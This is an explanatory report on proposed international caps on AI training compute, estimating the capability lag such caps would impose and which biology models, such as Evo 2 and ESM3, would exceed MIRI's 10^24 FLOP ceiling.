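# What medicine, biodefence and the economy would lose if AI training were capped below the frontier

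## What a training cap would forbid and what it would leave in use

A training cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several groups worried about catastrophic risks from AI want governments to adopt such a cap by international agreement. Some propose a rollback cap, set at or below the size of the leading training runs of 2025, which would require new runs to be smaller than runs that companies have already completed. Developers could not build certain future models, and whatever those models would have added to medicine, science, defence against epidemics or ordinary business would come late or never. Estimating these losses requires knowing which activities the proposals would forbid and which they would allow.

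### Training, post-training and running a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers (its parameters) arranged in a fixed structure. Training exposes the model to data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the outputs improve. The size of a training run is usually measured in total floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of NVIDIA's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so a run of 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) would occupy about 5,300 chips for a week.

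Developers first pre-train a model, which teaches it general patterns from a huge body of text or other data and takes most of the FLOP. They then adapt it in post-training, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers or by rewarding successful ones. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of the pre-training total, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Yet they cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training FLOP.

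Inference, or running a finished model, is separate from training it. When a chemist types in a question and gets an answer, the model's parameters do not change. A cap on training does not by itself restrict inference.

### Why the proposals count operations

Advocates of caps worry about what models can do, and would rather limit that directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about AI more capable than people, explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* why it would cap training FLOP instead. Nobody can know a model's capabilities until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain. A developer can estimate training FLOP before the run begins, and an outsider can check it by monitoring the chips. Larger runs also tend to produce more capable models,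 and they cost more, so a high enough threshold doesn't affect small developers.

The link between FLOP and capability is loose, as MIRI concedes. Better data and algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Heim and Koessler concluded from this that a threshold should work as a first filter, picking out models that deserve a closer look, and should generally not determine what happens to them afterwards. Existing law mostly follows that pattern. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one usable for many tasks) poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must then test it, secure it and report serious incidents. A United States executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required reports above 10^26 FLOP. Neither rule prohibits a training run of any size, whereas a cap would ban runs on the basis of the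 same crude measure.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a full draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers can build it safely, which could take decades.

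Anyone could train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit the training code and data in advance and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would check that the run used only techniques on an approved list. Training above 10^24 would be illegal. Post-training would have a lower ceiling of 10^23, and any further training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training. The coalition could change all these numbers, though MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still lists the same ones.

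A small laboratory could reach the bottom threshold, 10^22 FLOP, in about a week with sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The same chips would reach the 10^24 limit in two years. MIRI estimates that a run at that limit would cost around a million dollars, so the ban begins far below the budgets of the large AI companies. MIRI compares the limit with the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, at roughly 5 × 10^24. The ban would make it illegal to repeat either run, though neither model was at the frontier, the group of most capable general-purpose models of its day.

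A cap on FLOP alone would become less effective over time, because algorithmic progress keeps lowering the computation that a given capability requires. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery and materials science, would stay legal and be encouraged, provided it doesn't advance general capabilities. That distinction may be hard to apply, since a technique that speeds up training for a protein model could well do the same for a chatbot. A new international technical body would have to rule on such cases.

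The monitoring would also apply more widely than the ban. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection, whatever its owner used it for. The draft's list of examples includes every supercomputer. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

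The draft invites exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the technical body's director-general considers safe. An exempt project could train above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or be presumed approved in the band below. But no medical exemption would exist at the start. Someone would have to request one, and either the United States or China could veto it. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was less strict. It let two-thirds of a 15-member council grant an exemption, and it treated a run in the monitored band as approved if the agency didn't respond within 30 days, unless the agency gave notice that it needed longer.

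### Existing models stay in use

The rollback applies to new training runs. People could keep using models built before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and data centres could keep serving existing versions of products such as ChatGPT. This is partly because no authority could recall models whose developers have published the parameters. By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them had published parameters.

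A drug company that relied on a frontier model the day before the agreement would still have it the day after. It would lose the improvement it would otherwise have received, minus whatever it could get from new models under the cap and modest updates to old ones. The size of the loss would depend partly on when the agreement was signed, because every model finished before then would remain permitted. MIRI imagined the agreement starting one to two years after it wrote.

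The old models would become outdated, however. The post-training allowance of 10^23 FLOP is about 3% of the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which is enough for fine-tuning at the usual 1%. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 1% would be 10^24 FLOP, ten times the allowance. The largest models, presumably the most useful, would therefore get the smallest updates relative to their original training. Users could still improve their prompts, because prompting changes no parameters.

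Permission to run a model is also conditional. If inspectors could not confirm that a set of chips was doing no prohibited training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues left running models largely unrestricted because of an August 2025 judgment that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence just by being run. They say that if someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe in use, or could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well. An estimate that assumes every existing model stays available is therefore less reliable the later the agreement arrives.

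### What the authors concede, and why they accept it

Scher and colleagues say that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They say it would also give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. MIRI says that setting the thresholds too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table", but does not estimate how much.

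Scher and colleagues would accept the losses from a cap because nobody knows where the danger begins. Companies can use small experiments to predict how well a larger model will predict text, but that score is an imperfect guide to the model's abilities, and the prediction assumes that algorithms and data stay the same. So nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction at around 10%, and they cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They consider 10% far more risk than any government tolerates elsewhere. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the right response is to brake hard.

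MIRI believes that the frontier models of late 2025 were not yet dangerous in the way that concerns it, but it sets the limit far below them as a safety margin. The cap would therefore ban some models that MIRI thinks harmless. Part of the lost value would come from these models, and advocates and critics of the cap need not disagree about their risk. Even with this margin, MIRI describes the 10^24 limit as a gamble that no one could train a superintelligence at that scale with the methods available when the agreement begins. Someone who thinks the threshold for catastrophic danger is a long way off, or doubts that there is one, would see the cap as giving up the same benefits for much less protection.

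The main motive for the draft is fear of losing control over AI, but some advocates of caps also cite the risk of biological and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues list the development of novel biological weapons among the risks a halt would reduce, and MIRI notes that AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices seeking biological or chemical weapons.

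### Other ceilings

Proposals with the same general aim differ a thousandfold in the limit they set. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP, which he notes was more than any system had then used. He would also cap the speed at which a model runs at 10^20 FLOP per second, which he roughly equates to 100,000 H100s. MIRI's proposal would mostly monitor the running of models rather than limit it directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes what it calls a pause button for large training runs, and also includes faster development of biological and chemical weapons among the dangers. It mentions 10^25 FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling, above which scrutiny would increase. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026)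 lists that figure as a prohibition, although Koopmanschap worked on both papers. It also lists *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, with a ban at 10^27 FLOP.

| Proposal | Ceiling on one run | Rules below the ceiling | Largest lawful run compared with gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 | One fifth |
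| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | No lower tier given | Twice |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^25 | 200 times |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | Reporting from 10^25 | 200 times |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 1,000, which is about five years of growth at the rate Heim and Koessler report: the training FLOP of leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. MIRI's cap would restrict developers immediately. No model built by the time Aguirre proposed his cap would have exceeded it, and it would cause losses only once developers wanted to go past 10^27 FLOP. An estimate of the losses from one of these caps therefore can't be applied directly to another.

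A fixed ceiling on training differs from a limit on the pace of progress. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers reach a given level of capability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes doing this by limiting the share of a company's computing that goes to research on more capable models. Such a limit delays larger models, while a fixed ceiling keeps them illegal until governments raise it.

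## How far a capped world would fall behind

The loss from a training cap is the difference between a future with the cap and one without it. Nobody can observe both, so an analyst has to assume what the uncapped future, or baseline, would look like. That choice can change an estimate more than any later assumption about medicine or markets.

### Three possible baselines

The simplest baseline is AI frozen as it is today. Against that baseline, a cap would cause almost no loss, because existing models stay legal. Few people would forecast that AI will stand still, but anyone who argues that little would be lost because existing models stay in use has assumed it, perhaps by accident. The opposite mistake is to count everything AI now contributes to the economy as a loss, when a cap would mostly leave current uses alone.

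A second baseline assumes that progress would continue at its recent rate without a cap. The losses are then the benefits of the models that developers would have trained. Most of this section uses that baseline, though the recent rate is hard to determine.

The third possibility is that progress would have slowed anyway. Money, chips or electricity might run short, or the companies might hold back. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic, which develops Claude. According to a comment by Vladimir Nesov on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has also delayed one large pre-training run to January 2027. If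 the companies would have slowed down without a treaty, the treaty would not be the cause of that part of the delay.

### Turning operations into years

Training compute, measured in FLOP, isn't enough to measure how far behind a capped world would be, because methods also improve. The usual measure that accounts for both is effective compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, defines it as training compute times the "compute multipliers" that researchers have found. For example, a technique that gets the same result with a third of the operations has a multiplier of three.

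Suppose that on the day of signing, the largest training run is R times the cap. In the baseline, the training FLOP of leading models grows c-fold a year and algorithmic progress makes each operation g times as productive. After t years the frontier has (gc)^t times the effective compute it had at signing. Developers under the cap cannot add operations, but they can use the better methods, so their best new model has g^t / R. The capability lag L is the number of years one must go back in the baseline to find a frontier at that level:

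(gc)^(t − L) = g^t / R

Taking logarithms and solving for L gives

L = (t ln c + ln R) / ln(gc)

A frontier of 10^26 FLOP and MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 give R = 100. If frontier training FLOP grows fourfold a year, the long-run rate, and methods improve threefold a year, the lag at signing is ln 100 / ln 12, or about 1.9 years. After five years it is (5 ln 4 + ln 100) / ln 12, or about 4.6 years. The lag grows by 0.56 years each year, so the capped world still advances, at a little under half the baseline's speed.

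An agreement that also stopped research on training methods, as MIRI's draft largely would, removes g^t from the capped side. The lag becomes t + ln R / ln(gc), so it grows by one year every year and is about 6.9 years at the end of year five.

These figures describe newly trained models, but people can keep using older ones. The best available model will be one trained before the cap until a capped run matches it, which happens when g^t = R, or after ln R / ln g years. For R = 100, this takes 4.2 years if methods improve threefold a year and 2.6 years if they improve sixfold. Until then, users trail the baseline by however long the agreement has been in force, so they are one year behind after one year. If research stops, capped runs never match the old models, and after five years users are 5.0 years behind, rather than the 6.9 years for newly trained models. The initial 1.9-year gap affects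 only people who need a new model, perhaps because the old ones lack recent knowledge or the right kind of data.

A lag in years can also hide how much the capped world is missing. The uncapped frontier has R × c^t times the effective compute of the best new capped model, whatever the value of g. After five years the ratio is 100 × 4^5, or 102,400. If methods improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, the ratio stays the same but the lag falls from 4.6 years to 3.6, because each year of lag represents more progress. Anyone who multiplies a lag by a value per year therefore has to take both from the same baseline.

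The table shows the results of this calculation for the three baselines, again with R = 100. In every row but the first, methods improve threefold each year with or without the cap. The last row is the extreme case of a slowdown, in which the largest runs would have stopped growing on the day of signing.

| Baseline | Yearly growth in training FLOP | Lag of the best available model after five years | Uncapped frontier's advantage in effective compute |
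|---|---|---|---|
| Today's models frozen | None | None | None |
| Recent rates continue | Fourfold | 4.6 years | 102,400 times |
| Growth slows | Twofold | 4.5 years | 3,200 times |
| Growth in FLOP stops | None | 4.2 years | 100 times |

If computation grows more slowly, the capped world's lag barely changes, but the frontier loses most of its advantage in effective compute. The value of that advantage has to be estimated separately, because a thousandfold increase might transform drug design and do little for customer service, or the reverse.

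Other groups propose higher caps, which would give much shorter lags. With the frontier at 10^26 FLOP, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would start with a lag of 0.9 years, which would grow to 3.7 years after five years. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would not restrict anyone for the first 1.7 years, and its lag after five years would be 1.9 years.

### How much computation frontier models use

Until recently, outsiders could only guess the value of R, because AI companies keep their training FLOP secret. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, counting post-training. backslashN quotes Kaplan, who gave the figure, as saying that many of the models "used considerably less". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation used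 to train Claude, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

So R = 100 is a reasonable round figure for MIRI's cap, though "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10^26 FLOP, and he tentatively uses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0. That would make R 300, and capped developers would need 5.2 years to match it if methods improved threefold a year. If a frontier model took only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, R would be 30 and the wait 3.1 years. The lag of the best available model after five years varies less, from 4.2 years at R = 30 to 5.0 years at R = 300, because R enters the formula only through its logarithm.

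R also depends on when the agreement is signed. If frontier runs grow fourfold a year, a two-year wait raises R from 100 to 1,600. New models under the cap would then need 6.7 years to match the frontier at signing, but the old models that everyone keeps would reflect two more years of progress.

Anthropic's disclosure also bears on c and g. McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, not just more computation. If so, the worked example may have the right overall growth rate but divide it wrongly between compute and methods. Suppose that training FLOP doubles each year and methods improve sixfold. Effective compute still grows twelvefold a year, but the lag after five years is 3.2 years instead of 4.6, because the cap restricts training compute, which now contributes less to growth than methods do.

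*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note by You from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But these totals also cover experiments and running models for customers, so a company's largest training run need not grow as fast as its spending.

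If better methods supply most of the progress, a cap that leaves research alone causes smaller losses than the worked example suggests, but it also gives less protection. backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, since a dangerous model might fit on a cluster too small for inspectors to notice. Another commenter infers that secret projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. He guesses that the new methods of 2026 reduce the computation needed by about a factor of three, in which case a model at the level of Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish concludes that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 misses some capable models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for the rules that apply to large developers.

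### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure for g comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which MIRI cites while adding that the trend in more recent data appears to be much faster. Most tests of AI become too easy within months or years, so a single test can't track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a statistical model to place many tests and many AI models on one numerical scale, so that two AI models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, and describes its estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

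Estimates of threefold and sixfold yearly gains may count as consistent in this literature, but they imply different delays under a cap. New models would regain the old frontier after 4.2 years with threefold gains and after 2.6 years with sixfold gains. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside the companies, which would shorten the delay to two years.

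Davidson also guesses how a company would arrive at such a number. The company would estimate how many FLOP its 2025 methods would have needed to match its 2026 model's performance, then divide by the FLOP it used to train the 2026 model. In his invented example, the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP and the new model took 3 × 10^25, a gain of about three. The calculation covers only what the company chose to measure, at the scale where it was working.

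MIRI would consider a quick recovery under the cap a failure of the agreement. The approved list would allow only training techniques that predate the agreement. If inspectors could enforce that, capped models would never catch up, and users would be as many years behind as the agreement was old. The optimistic figures therefore apply to a cap without research restrictions, or to one whose restrictions some research evades.

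### Whether the recent acceleration will last

A projection based on recent rates depends on which period it uses, because several measures of AI progress have sped up at different times and by different amounts. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards successful attempts. However, one of the four measures Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration. It came from a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

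METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests, and is 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

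Suppose the doubling is real and means that effective compute now grows 144-fold a year instead of twelvefold. If the whole increase comes from better methods, g is 36. New models under a cap of 10^24 would then match the old frontier in 1.3 years, and after five years the lag would be 2.3 years. Few people would put much weight on those numbers, but they show how much one contested estimate can change the result.

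The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the two accelerations are cumulative. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but each company sped up only once, according to a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). On that reading, Anthropic's speedup may come from the same shift to reasoning models, a year later. The baseline would then still include the faster rate, but not a further doubling of that rate every year or two.

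The most dramatic figures concern pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) worked with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham to fit two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI's logarithmic measure of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

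That factor can't go straight into the formula, because larger runs and better methods both reduce the loss, but neither does so in simple proportion. Kaplan points out that the measure also omits reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. For the same reason, progress before 2026 was faster than the slow fall in loss suggests. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI made nearly all its gains in post-training. He also reports a concern, which he doubts, that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of text was small.

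In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter called gw offers a simpler explanation for the bend, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once to a large stock of unused computing power. If so, the jump would happen only once, and extending the line from February 2026 would exaggerate the baseline and therefore the loss from a cap. METR has offered another hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain why the models' loss broke its trend when the capability indices did not. The Swedish site Techkoll describes this hypothesis in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

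Twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute is better treated as one case among several than as a forecast. There is good evidence that progress has been faster since 2024, but much weaker evidence that it will continue to accelerate.

### Why a cap could slow research that remains legal

The formula uses the same g for the capped world and the baseline. This probably overstates g for the capped world, even if the agreement doesn't restrict research, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips.

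Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Progress requires both researchers to develop ideas and computing power to test them. If labour stays the same and research computing falls by half, progress drops to 73% of its former rate. Threefold yearly improvement becomes about 2.2-fold, and the time that capped models need to match the old frontier rises from 4.2 years to 5.7. If research computing falls to a tenth, progress drops to 35% of its former rate, yearly improvement falls to about 1.5-fold, and matching the old frontier takes nearly 12 years.

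A cap on single training runs would not necessarily reduce the computing used for research, because a company barred from doing one huge run could use the same chips for thousands of small experiments. Even without MIRI's research restrictions, total spending would probably fall over time, because investors pay for experiments partly in the hope of a better frontier model. Nobody has measured how much it would fall.

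Small experiments may also be a poor substitute for large ones, because some methods help little in small training runs and a lot in big ones. Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of a model at a time. It might reduce the compute needed by 10% or so at 10^20 FLOP, and by three quarters at 10^25. Part of the measured gain from methods in recent years would then have come from growth in the runs that used them. To correct for this, Davidson tests the new methods at the old scale, which in his example reduces the yearly gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold. He was asking whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, and he thinks the effect is small in that case because companies probably measure their gains every few months. A cap would hold the scale fixed for years at a hundredth of the frontier, so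 the correction could well be larger. Even with a 2.5-fold gain each year, capped models would take five years to regain the old frontier.

A cap would also slow improvements in the AI assistants that researchers use. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI that helps with the research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because faster researchers give a company reason to buy more computing power, which also speeds up progress. Either way, Cotra argues that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so AI must help more and more just to sustain the faster pace. She estimates that Anthropic's researchers now need to work about ten times as fast as they would unaided. Under a cap, they would keep their current assistants but get better ones much later, so progress would presumably slow down again over time.

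In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker forecast AI capability from growth in computation. They measure capability by the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Time horizons and computation have both grown exponentially since 2019. They show that if investment in computation also drives algorithmic progress, the time horizon's growth rate should be proportional to that of computation.

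In the baseline where progress slows anyway, yearly growth in FLOP falls from fourfold to twofold. That halves the growth rate, so on their reasoning g would fall from 3 to about 1.7. After five years the uncapped frontier would have about 500 times the effective compute of the best model available under the cap, rather than 3,200 times, and that model would still be one from before the agreement. Their theory assumes that AI cannot improve AI in a loop without more chips, so if such a loop has started, the theory may understate progress in both worlds.

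Other factors could narrow the gap. Anthropic has pointed out that a limit on pre-training alone would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and use the time to look for better ways to train, as Lorica reports. A cap on total training FLOP would rule out the first option for new models but make the second more rewarding. Lifland and colleagues expect that people would keep making existing models cheaper to run even during a complete pause on frontier training. A hospital or laboratory could then get more work from an old model for the same money, a gain the lag formula omits because it counts only training.

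## Which biomedical models need more compute than a cap allows

Medicine loses a benefit under a cap only if that benefit depends on training the cap forbids. This depends on which model the benefit needs, whether that model already exists and, if not, how many FLOP its training would take. A hospital that reads scans with an existing model loses nothing at first. Under MIRI's thresholds, a laboratory could train a new protein model freely with 10^21 FLOP, but would need approval at 10^23 and an exemption at 3 × 10^24. If a benefit needs a better general-purpose model, the loss depends on the capability lag, even if the biology models are small.

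### How large biology models are

Specialised biology models learn mainly from biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences. In 2026 Epoch AI published a survey, commissioned by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, of 1,196 AI models used in biology, most of them specialised. The researchers searched two databases of academic papers and a chemistry preprint server for models released since September 2024, and found about 34,000 candidates. One language model discarded irrelevant papers, first by title and abstract and then by full text, and another extracted details such as each model's size and training data. People reviewed the 72 most notable entries and every entry for which the survey reports safeguards. The survey omits papers that Epoch AI would have had to buy individually, and it can cover little of what drug companies build for themselves.

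Training compute is known for only a small share of these models. The figures Epoch AI found range from 10^17 FLOP, which one A100 chip could perform in about five minutes, to 10^24 FLOP. The largest biology runs used about 100 times less compute than frontier runs. MIRI's ceiling is also about 100 times below a frontier of 10^26 FLOP, so it falls near the top of the biology range. It would allow training of nearly all the surveyed models and prohibit a few of the largest.

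More models would need approval than would be banned. The 2023 United States executive order set a lower reporting threshold for biology models, at 10^23 FLOP. Over a dozen models were already within a factor of ten of that threshold at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. New training runs of that size would need approval under MIRI's proposal.

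Many laboratories may be unable to afford a training run large enough to reach the cap. Universities produce most of the models in the survey, and few academic groups could pay even the lower of two estimates for a 10^24 run. Epoch AI puts the cost in the high millions of dollars. MIRI puts it at about a million, but assumes renting the newest chips and running them at half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic.

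About one model in five (253 of the 1,196) is a fine-tuned version of an existing one. The most common base model, used for 58 of them, is ESM-2, a protein language model. It treats a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to predict hidden letters. ESM-2 and its rivals would stay in use under a cap, and MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is more than most biology models need for their entire training. Fine-tuning could therefore continue largely as before, though the base models would grow older.

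### Whether data or compute is the tighter limit

Epoch AI thinks biology models are limited more by a shortage of good data than by a shortage of compute. If so, a cap would take away compute that developers could not have used well anyway. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the slow growth of the data makes it plausible. The Protein Data Bank, the main public store of experimentally determined protein structures, held about 213,000 structures when Epoch AI examined it for the earlier study, and had grown by 6.5% in a year. A developer who quadruples the training FLOP on such a collection mostly shows the model the same structures again.

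Epoch AI counted roughly 7 billion known protein sequences, about ten times as many as the leading models had used. But biologists don't know what most of those proteins do.

Basecamp Research, a company, is trying to remove the data limit by collecting DNA from environments that public databases cover poorly. In *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026) trained a family of DNA models on its collection, which then held more than 10 billion new genes. They trained models of three sizes on the company's data and on an equal amount of public data from similar sources. Prediction error fell faster with added compute on the company's data. Many of the researchers work for the company, which has an interest in the result. If they are right, better data makes extra compute more valuable, so a cap would do more harm as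 data improves. Basecamp Research has since announced a "Trillion Gene Atlas", which would be about 100 times larger than the collection used in the paper if it reached a trillion genes.

### When the trend meets a ceiling

Epoch AI has also estimated how fast training compute is growing for the largest biology models. It separated language models of proteins and DNA from models built for one task, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of a protein. In each group, it included only models that ranked among the four largest when they appeared. Training compute for the language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021 (uncertainty range 2.0 to 6.0). Compute for the task-specific models has grown 2.2-fold a year (1.1 to 7.4) and is about a tenth as large. Each estimate rests on fewer than twenty models.

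Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, took 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the training compute of biological language models grows 3.7-fold a year, it would rise from that level to 10^25 FLOP in ln(10 / 2.25) / ln 3.7, or 1.1 years.

| Ceiling | If runs grow 2-fold a year | 3.7-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Already passed | Already passed | Already passed |
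| 10^25 FLOP | April 2027 | April 2026 | December 2025 |
| 10^27 FLOP | End of 2033 | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |

The one large 2026 model with a published figure falls well short of this trend. The largest of Munsamy and colleagues' EDEN models took 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than Evo 2 took a year earlier. Growth of 3.7-fold would have given about 8 × 10^24. A company may have done a larger run without publishing it. But it would be unwise to assume that biology models will reach Aguirre's 10^27 ceiling this decade, and it would probably be years before a cap at that level restricted them.

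Task-specific models have more room to grow, even under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If the largest of them used 10^23 FLOP today, they would reach the ceiling in 2.9 years at the central growth rate. The uncertainty range runs from about one year to 24 years, so the estimate is of little use for planning.

### Evo 2 and other borderline models

Evo 2 shows how an outsider can check a model against a cap. Training compute for models of this type is roughly

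FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is one unit of training data, which for Evo 2 is a single letter of DNA. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters, so its training took an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than twice MIRI's limit.

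*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the paper by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues that introduced the model, gives a figure of 2.25 × 10^24 operations. The agreement is only limited confirmation, because the paper's figure is also an estimate and matches what the rule gives for the model's exact count of 40.3 billion parameters. The figure ignores the numerical precision of each operation. MIRI's draft would count either the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so inspectors would get the same number or a larger one.

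Brixi and colleagues list ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters, with 771 billion tokens and 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule gives only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for those inputs, which is less than half the listed figure and well under the ceiling. Presumably the developers went through their data more than once, which uses more compute. A regulator who looked only at the size of the dataset, and not at the number of passes through it, would have allowed a run that broke the limit.

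Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* reports that Evo 2 took about 150 times as much compute as AlphaFold, which implies roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP for AlphaFold. The article does not specify whether it means AlphaFold 2 or AlphaFold 3, so the table gives them a single row. Both are far enough below the ceiling that the difference should not affect whether they are banned, although it could affect whether a run needs approval.

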